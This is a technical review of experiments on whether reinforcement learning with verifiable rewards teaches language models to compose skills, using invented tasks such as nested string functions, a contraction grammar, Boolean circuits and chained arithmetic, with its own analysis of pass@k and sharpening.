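No theorem settles whether real language models use the same procedure for short and long problems, so researchers have tested this with invented tasks. With ordinary mathematics or code, few people know which problems and solutions a model saw in pretraining, so a success after reinforcement learning may come from text the model partly memorized. Made-up names and rules keep invented problems out of the pretraining data. Researchers also choose the primitives, can measure the model's accuracy on each one, and can set the exact depth of each problem.

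In three such experiments, models trained with RLVR on compositions solved problems that their base models did not solve in 512 or 1,024 attempts.

### Nested string functions

Yuan and colleagues started with a base model that had learned 25 string functions one at a time. They then split the functions into two sets, using problems built from one set for RLVR and problems built from the other for testing. The model had practised the test functions only individually, so a gain on the tests can't come from memorising particular pairs.

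One run trained on single functions, one on pairs, and one on an equal mix of the two. Training on single functions left accuracy at depth three near zero. Both runs that included pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to around 30% at depth three and from 1% to 15% at depth four, although neither had trained on anything deeper than two. Accuracy at depth two reached 64% after training on pairs.

These figures suggest that training made accuracy fall more slowly with depth. Each added function cut the base model's accuracy about fivefold, from under 25% at depth two to 5% and then 1%. It cut the trained model's accuracy only by about half, from 64% to 30% and then 15%. An improvement at every step would produce this pattern, because its effect multiplies along the chain. The base model also succeeded often enough at depth two for training to start. Even at a 10% success rate, a group of 16 attempts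 would have contained at least one success 81% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors in answers to depth-three problems. More than half of the base model's answers ignored the nesting, but after RLVR on pairs, the model no longer made this error. Of its answers, 28.1% were correct, and another 55% followed the nesting but got a function wrong. The model trained only on single functions had the same pattern of errors as the base model. Training on pairs had evidently corrected how the model interpreted and carried out nested expressions, rather than just making each function a little more reliable.

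The model still applied each function less reliably inside a nest than alone. About a third of the answers that followed the nesting were fully correct. If errors were independent, that would mean 70% accuracy per function, compared with about 90% on single-function questions. Some functions lengthen the string, for example by putting brackets around every character, which may make the next step harder.

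### A gap that widens with more attempts

Studies of general-purpose models often find that the base model catches up with its trained version as both get more attempts. Yuan and colleagues saw this at depths one and two, but at greater depths the gap grew with more attempts. At depth five, the trained model led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. They argue that the usual catch-up occurs partly because models are tested and trained on problems that the base model already solves within the sampling budget, so training puts little pressure on it to learn anything new. They also warn that a benchmark of mixed difficulty can hide real gains on its hardest problems.

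The result shows that what happens on easy problems is a poor guide to what happens on hard ones, since the same training run produced both patterns. But a widening gap doesn't by itself show that the base model lacked the ability. Suppose training only makes success ten times more likely on a problem, raising P from 0.01% to 0.1%. The formula for pass@k gives:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Gap |
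|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| 1,024 | 9.7% | 64% | 54 points |
| 10,000 | 63% | ~100% | 37 points |
| 100,000 | ~100% | ~100% | ~0 points |

The gap between the two models widens until about 2,600 attempts and then closes. When both success rates are low, pass@k grows almost in proportion to k, and so does the difference between the models. Measurements that stopped at 1,024 attempts would show only the widening part of the curve. Yuan and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that training extended what the model can do within about 1,000 attempts, but is also compatible with a large amount of sharpening.

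Sharpening is an especially natural description of the results at depths three and four, where the base model already answered correctly in 5% and 1% of attempts and training made success about 6 and 15 times more likely. The evidence for a new ability comes mainly from deeper problems, where the trained model is also weak. If it had a 5% chance on every depth-five problem, it would solve nearly all of them within 1,024 attempts. It solved only about 30%, so its successes came from a minority of the problems. At depth eight, it solved about four of the 256 test problems (1.5%).

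The study also counts depth loosely in places. One problem labelled as depth two joins the outputs of two functions, so neither function needs the other's result. The shape of a composition can matter as much as its depth. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) warn that researchers often conflate composing skills with handling longer problems. They drew models' solutions to the Countdown number puzzle as trees of smaller calculations. During reinforcement learning, models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Even at the same depth, trees with most of the calculations on the right stayed fragile.

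### Transfer from strings to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues also used Countdown to test whether skill at composing carries over to another task. They first used rejection fine-tuning to teach some of their models the basic problems, which have only two numbers to combine. None of the models was trained on Countdown with reinforcement learning.

A model that knew the basics of both string functions and Countdown solved about 17% of three-number Countdown problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included nested functions raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the model trained on nested functions solved about 6%, and the other two solved almost none. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

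This suggests that training on nested functions taught something more general than how to parse those expressions, and that it helped only where the model already had the primitives. The evidence that the ability was new is weaker, because the model solved a sixth of the three-number problems before the string training, and an instruction-tuned model has seen a lot of multi-step arithmetic in pretraining. The string training may have led the model to work through problems in stages more consistently, which it already did some of the time in arithmetic.

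### Joining remembered facts with supplied ones

Another experiment used invented biographies. Some facts about the fictional people appeared only in the training data, so the model had to remember them, and others appeared only in the prompt. One question was about the best friend of the mentor of the employee of someone's sibling, which takes a chain of four facts to answer. The two primitives were following a chain of remembered facts and following a chain of facts from the prompt, and composite questions required both.

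The researchers prepared a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version learned the two primitives separately, and the other learned directly from composite questions. Both then received the same kind of RLVR on composite questions. The hardest test used relations, such as "mentored by", that were missing from the composite training data. On this test, the score rose during RLVR from 22% to 51% for the version taught primitives and from 26% to 33% for the version taught composites. Over three repetitions, the average scores after RLVR were 49% and 32%, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

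The effect on coverage also depended on what the model had learned before RLVR. If it had learned both primitives, the RLVR version stayed clearly ahead of its base model up to 512 attempts, the most tested, whereas if it had learned from composites, the base model had caught up by 32 attempts. Models that had learned only one of the two primitives did not generalise well after RLVR either. The same algorithm on the same kind of problem can produce either pattern of pass@k, so a study of a single base model can't show which is typical of reinforcement learning.

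Here too, training shifted the errors from the structure of the problem to its individual steps. The model became much better at moving between facts supplied in the prompt and facts it remembered. In the version taught primitives, 86% of the persistent errors involved facts from the prompt, and the first mistake came on average 19% of the way along the chain. After RLVR, 70% of the remaining errors involved remembered facts, and the first mistake came 72% of the way along.

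The base model could already combine the two primitives to some extent, since it answered about a quarter of the composite questions correctly before it had seen any. Training on just 50 composite examples, with either RLVR or ordinary fine-tuning, improved it significantly, which suggests that not much was missing. The experiment mainly tests new combinations and unfamiliar relations. It provides little evidence about greater depth, because the training questions already included chains of up to five facts.

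### A grammar in which every step can be checked

Yuan and colleagues started with a model pretrained on a large part of the internet, so some of its skill at composing might have come from that data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this by training a small model from scratch only on an invented grammar.

The grammar has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one or more short strings. For example, "a" can become "qs", "s" can become "iq", and "q" can become "nd". A contraction reverses an expansion. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions, with the full word written out before and after each step. In each RLVR problem, the model had to reduce a long word to a target letter. It could reduce "ndiq" to "a" by writing "qiq", then "qs", then "a".

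Answers could be at most 256 tokens long, and this limit defined the levels of difficulty. A solution that does one contraction at a time fits within the limit only at the easiest level, so at harder levels the model has to do more than one contraction per line. It can merge successive contractions, going straight from "qiq" to "a", or carry out separate ones at once, going from "ndiq" to "qs". Abdulsalam and colleagues call these macro and parallel contractions, and the pretraining data contained neither.

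The reward depended on the format and the final letter. Each line had to start with the word that ended the previous line, but the reward program did not check whether the grammar allowed each rewrite. A model could therefore have earned the reward by rewriting the given word directly as the target letter, even if the grammar did not allow it. The researchers checked every rewrite separately to see whether this happened.

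On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the RLVR model solved some of them within 16 attempts. During training, the model first became more reliable at single contractions, then began to combine them and kept reusing the valid combinations that worked. It mostly did not use false shortcuts, even though the reward would have accepted them.

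Whether this happened depended on the pretraining data. When choosing the next step of a chain, the generator multiplied the weight of every contraction by a number ρ. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, with equal basic weights, the contraction had a 25% chance of being chosen at ρ = 1 and a 57% chance at ρ = 4. Higher values of ρ produced more contractions and longer unbroken runs of them. Models pretrained at low ρ never reliably learned to combine steps, while at higher ρ the combinations appeared earlier and more often.

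To separate the two effects, the researchers made another data set with about as many contractions as the one at ρ = 2 but fewer in succession. A model pretrained on it behaved much like the one at ρ = 1, so seeing contractions carried out one after another mattered more than seeing many of them. This result partly supports both sides of the larger dispute. The combined steps were not in the pretraining data, but RLVR produced them only when the base model had already learned the procedure that they shorten.

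### The same test on Boolean circuits

Every combined step in the grammar is a particular string, so a model might just memorise the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model, on circuits of logic gates. A circuit computes true or false from its inputs, and the task is to simplify it step by step. The researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens, then fine-tuned the model on the meaning of each gate and on removing one gate at a time. The limit was 128 tokens, so on the harder circuits the model had to save between one and four lines by combining steps.

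The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit. It rarely solved the others, even in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts at the four harder levels, which had 40 circuits each. A solution counted only if every step was valid, and each success at these levels used at least one valid combined step.

They then grouped the combined steps by the rule behind them. "Xor" is true when its two inputs differ, so "Y xor Y" is always false.

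| Simplification | Needed during RLVR | Correct after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The model can't have memorised the first two as fixed strings, because the variable names changed from problem to problem. It also applied the third, which neither the fine-tuning examples nor the RLVR problems had required. All three replace part of the circuit with a constant and then remove it. The model never used the fourth, which works differently.

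The last row of the table counts against the explanation that Qwen3-4B had surely learned Boolean algebra in pretraining and only needed to connect the new tokens to it. The simplification in that row is a textbook rule called absorption, which should have appeared at least occasionally if general knowledge of Boolean algebra had produced the gains. The numbers are small, though, and four successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 23%.

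### Reinforcement learning compared with rejection fine-tuning

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training the model to imitate its own correct answers worked much less well than RLVR. If RLVR only made existing solutions more common, the two methods might be expected to work about equally well. They ran six rounds of rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs of functions, with new samples from the latest model in each round. Accuracy reached only 15% at depth two and never exceeded 2.6% at depth three, compared with 64% and 27% after RLVR. The fine-tuned model still ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to depth-three problems.

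In the grammar, rejection fine-tuning improved the model at first, but then the gains levelled off and the model began to write many invalid rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by how rejection fine-tuning and GRPO treat failed attempts. Suppose all four attempts in a group contain the same invalid rewrite, but only one reaches the target. GRPO gives the success an advantage of +1.73 and each of the three failures −0.58, so the advantages for that rewrite cancel out. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the success, so the model learns to copy the invalid rewrite.

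More generally, GRPO makes a feature of the attempts more common if

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) > 0,

where n of the G attempts succeed, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning sees only the first term. The two methods are closer than this suggests, because Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that, with unlimited fresh samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would push the model in the same direction as ordinary reinforcement learning. Their explanation concerns what happens in practice, when a model trains repeatedly on a limited number of accepted answers.

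The frequency of new samples matters too. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning on an invented counting task, in which the model filters and transforms a range of whole numbers, then computes a single result. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses before training, and used 27 trial runs to tune rejection fine-tuning but a single untuned recipe for GRPO. GRPO still scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on test problems. Three rounds of rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples closed about 30% of the largest gap. GRPO drew fresh samples 300 times, but it also learned from failures and used a higher learning rate, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most.

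The rejection fine-tuning data also included few answers to hard problems. On the mixed problem set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from hard problems, because the base model seldom solved them. Chaudhry cites other studies in which methods that imitate filtered answers come close to GRPO, and notes that these methods draw new samples at every round. In the biography experiment, fine-tuning on a mixture of primitives and composites reached 43% on unfamiliar relations, not far below RLVR's 51%. It would therefore be too strong to say that imitation can't teach composition.

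Chaudhry's results also show that beating rejection fine-tuning is not evidence of a new ability. The base model solved 98% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO made single attempts much more reliable without enlarging the set of problems the model could solve. So the evidence for a new ability in the string and grammar experiments has to come from their coverage results and changes in how the models worked.

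### What no success in 1,024 attempts shows

The grammar experiment comes closest to showing that a composition was absent, since the base model scored zero on both of the hardest levels. By the rule of three, 1,024 failures on a single problem put P below about 0.29%. A model that solves a problem in half of its 16-attempt runs has a P of about 4.2%. For any one problem, the two results show only that training made success at least 14 times more likely, which is just under 4 bits. The true factor could be far larger, but 1,024 attempts are too few to show that.

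Pooling the 16 test problems at each level gives a tighter limit. None of the 16,384 attempts at a level succeeded, so the average P there was probably below 0.02%. But with only 16 problems, a base model that could solve 17% of such problems within 1,024 attempts would still have a 5% chance of solving none of them.

The token limit matters more for interpreting the result. The base model had learned to write out one contraction at a time, and on the hard levels even a correct solution written this way can't fit into 256 tokens. Its scores of zero therefore don't show that it was unable to reduce those words to the target letter, and with a longer limit it might have solved some of them in its usual way. At any practical sampling budget, it did lack a way to shorten the work, which RLVR supplied using valid steps, but this is different from being unable to chain contractions at all.

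The sampling settings may also have contributed to the zeros. During RLVR in the grammar, the model sampled each token from only the five most likely. If the tests used the same setting, the model could not have produced a solution that needed a token ranked sixth or lower, however many attempts it made.

The audit and the known pretraining data are stronger evidence than the zeros. They show that the successful solutions used steps absent from the pretraining data, and they rule out nearly all other explanations involving remembered solutions. Someone who favours the sharpening view can still argue that the base model would have combined steps occasionally, given enough attempts. To test that, researchers would have to estimate the probability of a valid combined step directly, which is much easier than waiting for a complete solution.

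A trainer also can't tell from a score of zero whether RLVR will work. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) takes Yuan and colleagues' results to mean that a task can be learnable through training even if the base model never completes it, because the model may already have the component skills. But Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught a model the single steps of an invented programming task and saw no correct answer in 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step problems. After GRPO, the model still solved no more than 1% of such problems within 64 attempts.

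## Whether practice on single steps is enough: experiments that disagree

If a model fails at long chains only because its step errors multiply, practice on single steps should be enough to improve its performance on chains. Its success on chains would rise with the product of its success rates on the individual steps, even if it never saw a chain in training. If the model also lacks a way to combine the steps, the same practice would improve the steps but leave the chains nearly as hard as before. Several research groups have run versions of this test, and their results conflict.

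### An experiment in which single steps went a long way

Wang and colleagues used Algebrarium, a program that generates problems in invented algebraic systems. Each system has an operation that combines two elements. In one system, the elements are moves along a line, and distances are written in base 7 with the letters a to g as digits. To combine FWD(ad) with BACK(ef), the model has to decode them as 3 forward and 33 back, add them to get 30 back, and encode the result as BACK(ec). The other systems combine settings of a cipher machine, knitting instructions, and turns of a Rubik's Cube.

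All 12,800 training problems had a single operation, while the 800 test problems had two to five. Six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were each trained for 100 steps of GRPO. Of the test problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% afterward, and the average success rate among these was about 60%.

Wang and colleagues explain the gain with their example of a five-step chain. Raising step accuracy from 30% to 70% lifts the chain's success rate from 0.3^5, or 0.24%, to 0.7^5, or 17%, which is about 69 times as high. The chain could already succeed at the lower accuracy, since about 27% of runs of 128 attempts would include a success. Large improvements don't require extreme gains in step accuracy. A five-step problem that starts at a 2.3% success rate, the rule-of-three upper bound after 128 failures and no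 successes, reaches 60% if step accuracy rises from 47% to 90%.

They also tested the steps of each chain separately, giving the model the correct intermediate result each time, and multiplied the accuracies. The correlation between this product and accuracy on the whole chain was between 0.69 and 0.96. This shows that chains with harder steps are harder, but the correlation would be just as high if every chain succeeded half as often as the product predicts, so it does not rule out that combining steps adds errors of its own. No model in the experiment was trained on chains, so the experiment does not show how much more that training would have achieved.

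The tasks suited single-step practice in two ways. First, a "single" operation in the navigation system already consists of decoding, adding and encoding, each using the previous step's result. Second, a longer problem often calls for the same procedure as a short one. In the knitting system, K undoes k and P undoes p, so combining kp with PK gives kpPK, in which pP cancels and then kK does. A model that has learned to cancel neighbouring pairs can do the same to a string made from six elements.

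Single-step practice also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that maximises the average reward. Because the success rate on a chain is the product of the success rates on its steps, a drop in one necessary step can cancel the gains in the others.

### Chains that needed practice of their own

He and colleagues ran the comparison that the algebra experiment lacked. They trained one copy of a model on single operations and another on chains, using arrays, search trees and three other common ways of organising data. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 4, 3], since positions count from zero. A chain might continue by deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained both copies for 30 steps on problems of sizes 5 to 10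 and tested them on sizes up to 30.

They divided compositions into three levels:

| Level | What the model has to do | Effect of single-step practice on chains |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | Repeat one operation, such as insertion | Marginal gains |
| Multi-skill chain | Switch between operations, such as insertion and deletion | Little or no gain |
| Branch-merge graph | Work on separate branches and combine their results | Little gain, with accuracy soon near zero as problems grew |

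At all three levels, practice on chains improved accuracy on chains much more and preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct showed the same asymmetry on multi-skill chains. In a small test on tool use, practice on requests that needed one function call did not carry over to requests that needed several. That test is weaker evidence about composition, because the calls in one request don't necessarily use each other's results.

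He and colleagues explain the asymmetry by comparing the situations that arise in a chain with those in single-step practice. A situation c consists of the operations available at that point and their inputs. Let q(c) be the share of single-step practice that presents c, and μ_t(c) the probability of meeting it at step t of a chain with no mistakes so far. For a chain of T steps, the coverage factor is

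C = the largest value, over all situations c, of [μ_1(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c).

If ε is the model's error rate in single-step practice, they prove that

P(chain fails) ≤ C × ε.

C is at least T, and equals T when each situation makes up the same proportion of practice as it does of the chains. With ten steps and an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of chains then fail. But suppose one situation arises once in every chain and makes up only 0.5% of practice. C is then at least 200, so the upper limit on failure is above 100% and therefore uninformative. A model that always failed in that situation could get 99.5% of single steps right in practice and still fail every chain.

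In an extreme case of this kind from the proof, the model has to insert the numbers 1 to T into a list in order, and makes a mistake only on the last one. With 20 numbers, it gets 95% of the single steps right but never completes the chain. If errors were independent, it would complete the chain 36% of the time (0.95^20).

Branching tasks leave a larger gap. When two branches are ready at the same time, the model has to choose which to continue, a choice that never arises in single-step practice. There, q(c) is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee even if the model is perfect at single operations. Transfer from chains to single steps is easier to guarantee. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the chain, a model that fails 10% of chains makes mistakes on at most 10% of first steps.

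The theorem gives only an upper bound on how often a chain fails. Transfer can be poor when the coverage factor is large, but it doesn't have to be, and poor transfer does not prove that the model lacks a separate skill of combining steps. Two features of the training could have produced some of the asymmetry even if errors on single steps were the only problem.

The two copies differed in both the amount of practice and the strength of the training signal. Each made about 19,200 attempts, but a chain of 5 to 10 operations contains on average 7.5 times as many operations as a single-step problem. Chains also expose rare step errors that single-step practice seldom shows. GRPO sampled five attempts per problem, and it provides no training signal when all five succeed. If the model gets each operation right 97% of the time, independently, that would happen on 86% of single-operation problems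 but only 22% of ten-operation chains.

This explanation may still hold even though the two copies had similar accuracy on single operations in the multi-skill tests. A test of single operations can easily miss the difference between 97% and 99% accuracy, which over 30 operations becomes the difference between a 40% and a 74% success rate.

The same caution applies to the branching task, where the model had to build a segment tree, a structure that repeatedly splits a list in half and stores a summary of each part, such as its sum. All versions of the model scored near the ceiling on the single skills. But by He and colleagues' recipe, a tree over ten numbers takes 47 uses of those skills, and one over 30 numbers takes 147. At 99% accuracy per use, the model would complete the smaller tree 62% of the time, and at 95% only 9% of the time. "Near the ceiling" is therefore too imprecise to show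 whether combining the skills caused additional errors.

### Prior experience of chaining

Another experiment varied what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave the numbers 0 to 10 made-up names and set problems in arithmetic modulo 11, where results wrap around after 10. The model had to either apply a list of additions and multiplications to a starting number (evaluation problems) or find the starting number from the result (inversion problems).

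Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems of both types with two to five arithmetic steps. Some versions also learned from two-part problems, in which the answer to one problem becomes a number in the next. All versions then received reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on problems with three to five parts. Accuracy rose substantially in the versions that had seen two-part examples but did not improve in the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens composition but does not teach it from scratch. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

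This experiment tests whether practice on chains can start without earlier examples, not whether single-step practice is enough, because the reinforcement learning used chains. If the model never solved a three-part problem, GRPO had no success to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues' base model, by contrast, already solved some two-function problems. That difference could explain the conflicting results, though this is an inference. The long fine-tuning may also have taught the model to answer only one problem at a time.

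"From scratch" also needs qualifying. Even without two-part examples, the model had learned to carry results through up to five arithmetic steps, though not to carry the answer of one problem into another. It counts as having experience of composition if the primitive is an arithmetic step, but not if the primitive is a whole problem.

Another part of the study is closer to the original question because it compares practice on short problems with practice on long ones. One version of the model had learned only a backward method, which undoes the operations starting from the result. It solved almost all inversion problems with two to five steps, but only 38.9% of those with six to nine. RLVR on the short problems lowered the success rate on the long ones to 25.6%, while RLVR on the long problems raised it to 96.0%.

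The greater length of the problems must itself have made the model less reliable at each step, because a constant error rate per step can't explain the initial drop. To solve 38.9% of problems averaging 7.5 steps, a model with a constant error rate would need a step accuracy of about 88%, and it would then solve only about 64% of problems averaging 3.5 steps. The model already solved nearly all of these short problems, so practice on them could do little to make it more reliable on long ones.

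Training on short problems did help when the model had a choice of method. A version that had learned both a forward and a backward method at first chose between them at random. RLVR on short problems raised its accuracy on evaluation problems with six to nine steps from 64.3% to 91.5%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute this to better selection, since the forward method suits evaluation problems of any length. A version that had learned only the forward method already solved 97.1% of the long ones. The version with both methods only needed to learn which one to use, and it could learn this on short problems and apply it to long ones.

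In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that practice on single string functions helped a model solve four-function problems, but less than practice on three-function problems did. The model had first learned from worked solutions to three-function problems, and scored 4.8% on unfamiliar four-function problems. After 300 steps of RLVR on single functions it scored 14.8%, and after 300 steps on three-function problems instead it scored 42.6%. If the four functions succeeded independently and equally often, these scores would correspond to accuracies of about 47%, 62% and 81% per function.

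Practice on single functions tripled the success rate on chains in Kong and colleagues' experiment, but left accuracy at depth three near zero in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Kong and colleagues' model had already seen examples of chaining, while Yuan and colleagues' model had learned its functions only one at a time. Another is that Yuan and colleagues' model started at about 90% accuracy on single functions. Kong and colleagues' model started well below this, so it had more to gain from practising them.

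A further test removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning data. Adding them back as single-function problems improved performance on deeper chains only a little, while adding them back inside chains largely restored it. This is good evidence that practicing functions inside chains teaches something that practicing them alone does not, even when the model has seen chains before.

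The biography experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that a model fine-tuned only on the two separate skills correctly answered 35% of composite questions with familiar sequences of relations, while a model fine-tuned directly on composites answered 90%. RLVR then worked better from the first model, but this does not contradict the need for earlier examples of chaining, because each separate skill already involved following several facts in a row.

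Practice on combined problems also helps with less artificial tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%.

### Combinations that are more than a sequence

The test problems described so far mostly specify which steps to take. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested combinations in which the model has to work out how two mathematical skills fit together. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems that used each skill separately, and chose test problems that it could not solve by applying one skill and then the other.

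Training worked well on the separate skills: accuracy on one family of geometry problems started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 percentage points. But accuracy on most of the combined problems improved little or not at all. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the benefit.

One of their examples shows why this result is weak evidence about multiplying step errors. The training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, or for the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4. The answer is x^2 + 1, which has no real roots, so comparing the real roots of the two polynomials would miss it. The model needs to factor the polynomials fully or divide one by the other repeatedly. Even a model that had perfected both practised skills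 would still need either a step that was not in the training problems or the recognition that a method for whole numbers also works for polynomials.

The shape of a combination matters even when the number of operations is the same. Park and colleagues trained models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Every four-number solution uses three operations, so if only the number of operations mattered, all shapes would be equally hard. The table gives the average share of solutions that were correct when the model used each shape with division as the last operation:

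| Shape of the solution | Example | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) / (C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Three numbers on the left | (A − B / C) / D | 77% | 83% |
| Three numbers on the right | A / (B − C / D) | 61% | 80% |

The balanced shape, which models learned first, is also the shallowest, because neither side needs the other's result. The other two shapes have equal depth, so depth does not explain the difference between them. Park and colleagues attribute it to planning, because to write A / (B − C / D), the model must commit to dividing A before it has written the divisor. The pattern does not always hold, since the 7B model did slightly better with the three numbers on the right when subtraction was the last operation.

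They also removed the pattern A / B + C, and every four-number pattern built on it, from the training puzzles. The 1.5B model still learned to use these patterns. Before training, the models could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. Learning when to use a combination was evidently a large part of the task, and accuracy at addition or division would not measure it.

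### What differed between the experiments

The experiments on practice with single steps or short problems changed several things at once:

| Experiment | Relevant experience before RLVR | Practised on | Result on longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | General instruction-following models | Single algebraic operations | 22.6% of previously unsolved problems reached at least 12.5% success |
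| He and colleagues | General instruction-following models | Single data operations | Marginal or no gain |
| Yuan and colleagues | The functions, one at a time | Single functions | Stayed near zero at depth three |
| Kong and colleagues | Chains of three functions | Single functions | Rose from 4.8% to 14.8% at depth four |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, backward method | Problems of two to five steps | Problems of two to five steps | Fell from 38.9% to 25.6% on inversion problems of six to nine steps |

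The studies by Wang et al. and He et al. both used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the choice of starting model can't explain the whole disagreement. General experience of chaining can't either, since each model had the same pretraining in both studies. Experience with the particular task may still matter, as the string-function results suggest.

The prompts differed in how much they told the model about combining the steps. In the string task, the base model often ignored the nesting. The data-structure prompts listed the operations and told the model to apply them in order, so the model was less likely to misunderstand the notation. Single-step practice still transferred poorly, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of the data as it changed from one operation to the next.

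The results fit together best if single-step practice helps with chains only when the steps are unreliable enough for practice to improve them and appear in the chain in much the same form as in practice. The algebra tasks came close to meeting both conditions. Rewards started near zero, so the models had much to learn about single operations, and longer problems repeated the same kind of operation. In the data-structure tasks, single operations were often reliable already, while chains added switching, longer histories and branches. This explanation is inferred from separate studies, and no experiment here varied the two conditions independently.

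A direct test would train one model on complete chains and another on single steps from the middle of those chains, with the earlier work in the prompt. Both would practise the same number of operations, but the second would be rewarded only for the next step. If the second model then did as well on whole chains, ordinary single-step practice would fall short because it omits the situations in which the steps occur. If it did much worse despite equal accuracy on those steps, it would need to learn more than how to perform each step in context, such as how to plan the chain or recover from its own mistakes.

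## Staged training on problems the base model never solves

Practising whole chains helps only if the model sometimes completes one. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO makes no update, and rejection fine-tuning has no correct attempts to train on. Such failures are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics training set, and the model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

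Trainers can get a first success by adding easier problems, rewarding partial success or supplying part of a solution. Each method gives the model information that a pass/fail reward on the hard problem would not. If the model then learns the composition, the source of that information determines what we can conclude about the base model.

### Easier problems of the right kind

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, first tested whether a better algorithm would be enough. Their task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each leading out from a centre. The prompt lists the connections and names the end of one branch as the destination. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has to follow branches until it finds the right one.

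A standard variant of GRPO never earned a reward, and neither did three more elaborate methods. One of them scores each step by sampling continuations from the points just before and after it and comparing how many succeed, so every step scores zero when none succeed. Another method can take the continuations from a more capable model. This gave a usable signal about half the time, but the trained model often repeated characters or words.

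Mixing in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, solved the problem without changing the algorithm. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to check only two branches before answering. Graphs with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could look up the answer without backtracking. A mixture of all these sizes worked, so a trainer does not have to know in advance which size is right.

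One of the more capable models had trained only on the five-by-five graphs, but it solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. It had evidently learned a procedure that works at both sizes. Training added information through the choice of smaller graphs and their answers, and none of it was about any particular large graph.

### Lengthening chains in stages

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built longer problems by joining short ones from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one example, the model first works out that a babysitter earned $10. The next part sets the price of a wallet at ten times that amount and asks how much more money the buyer needs, which is $5. The last part uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter. The reward depends only on the final answer.

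They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on two-part chains, and so on up to five parts. Other copies received the same amount of training on single problems only or on five-part chains only. The table gives accuracy on test chains:

| Parts | Before training | Single problems only | Five-part chains only | Lengthened in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
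| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Each stage made successes more common at the next length. For example, training on chains of up to three parts raised accuracy on four-part chains from 6.7% to 15.6%, so the next stage began with more successes to reinforce.

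On chains of six to eight parts, longer than any in training, the staged model kept its lead up to 128 attempts, the largest number tested. Motwani and colleagues conclude that it acquired new capabilities. But as with the string functions, sharpening could also produce a lead over a limited number of attempts. The base model also solved 0.8% of seven-part chains on a single attempt, so it could already complete some chains longer than six parts.

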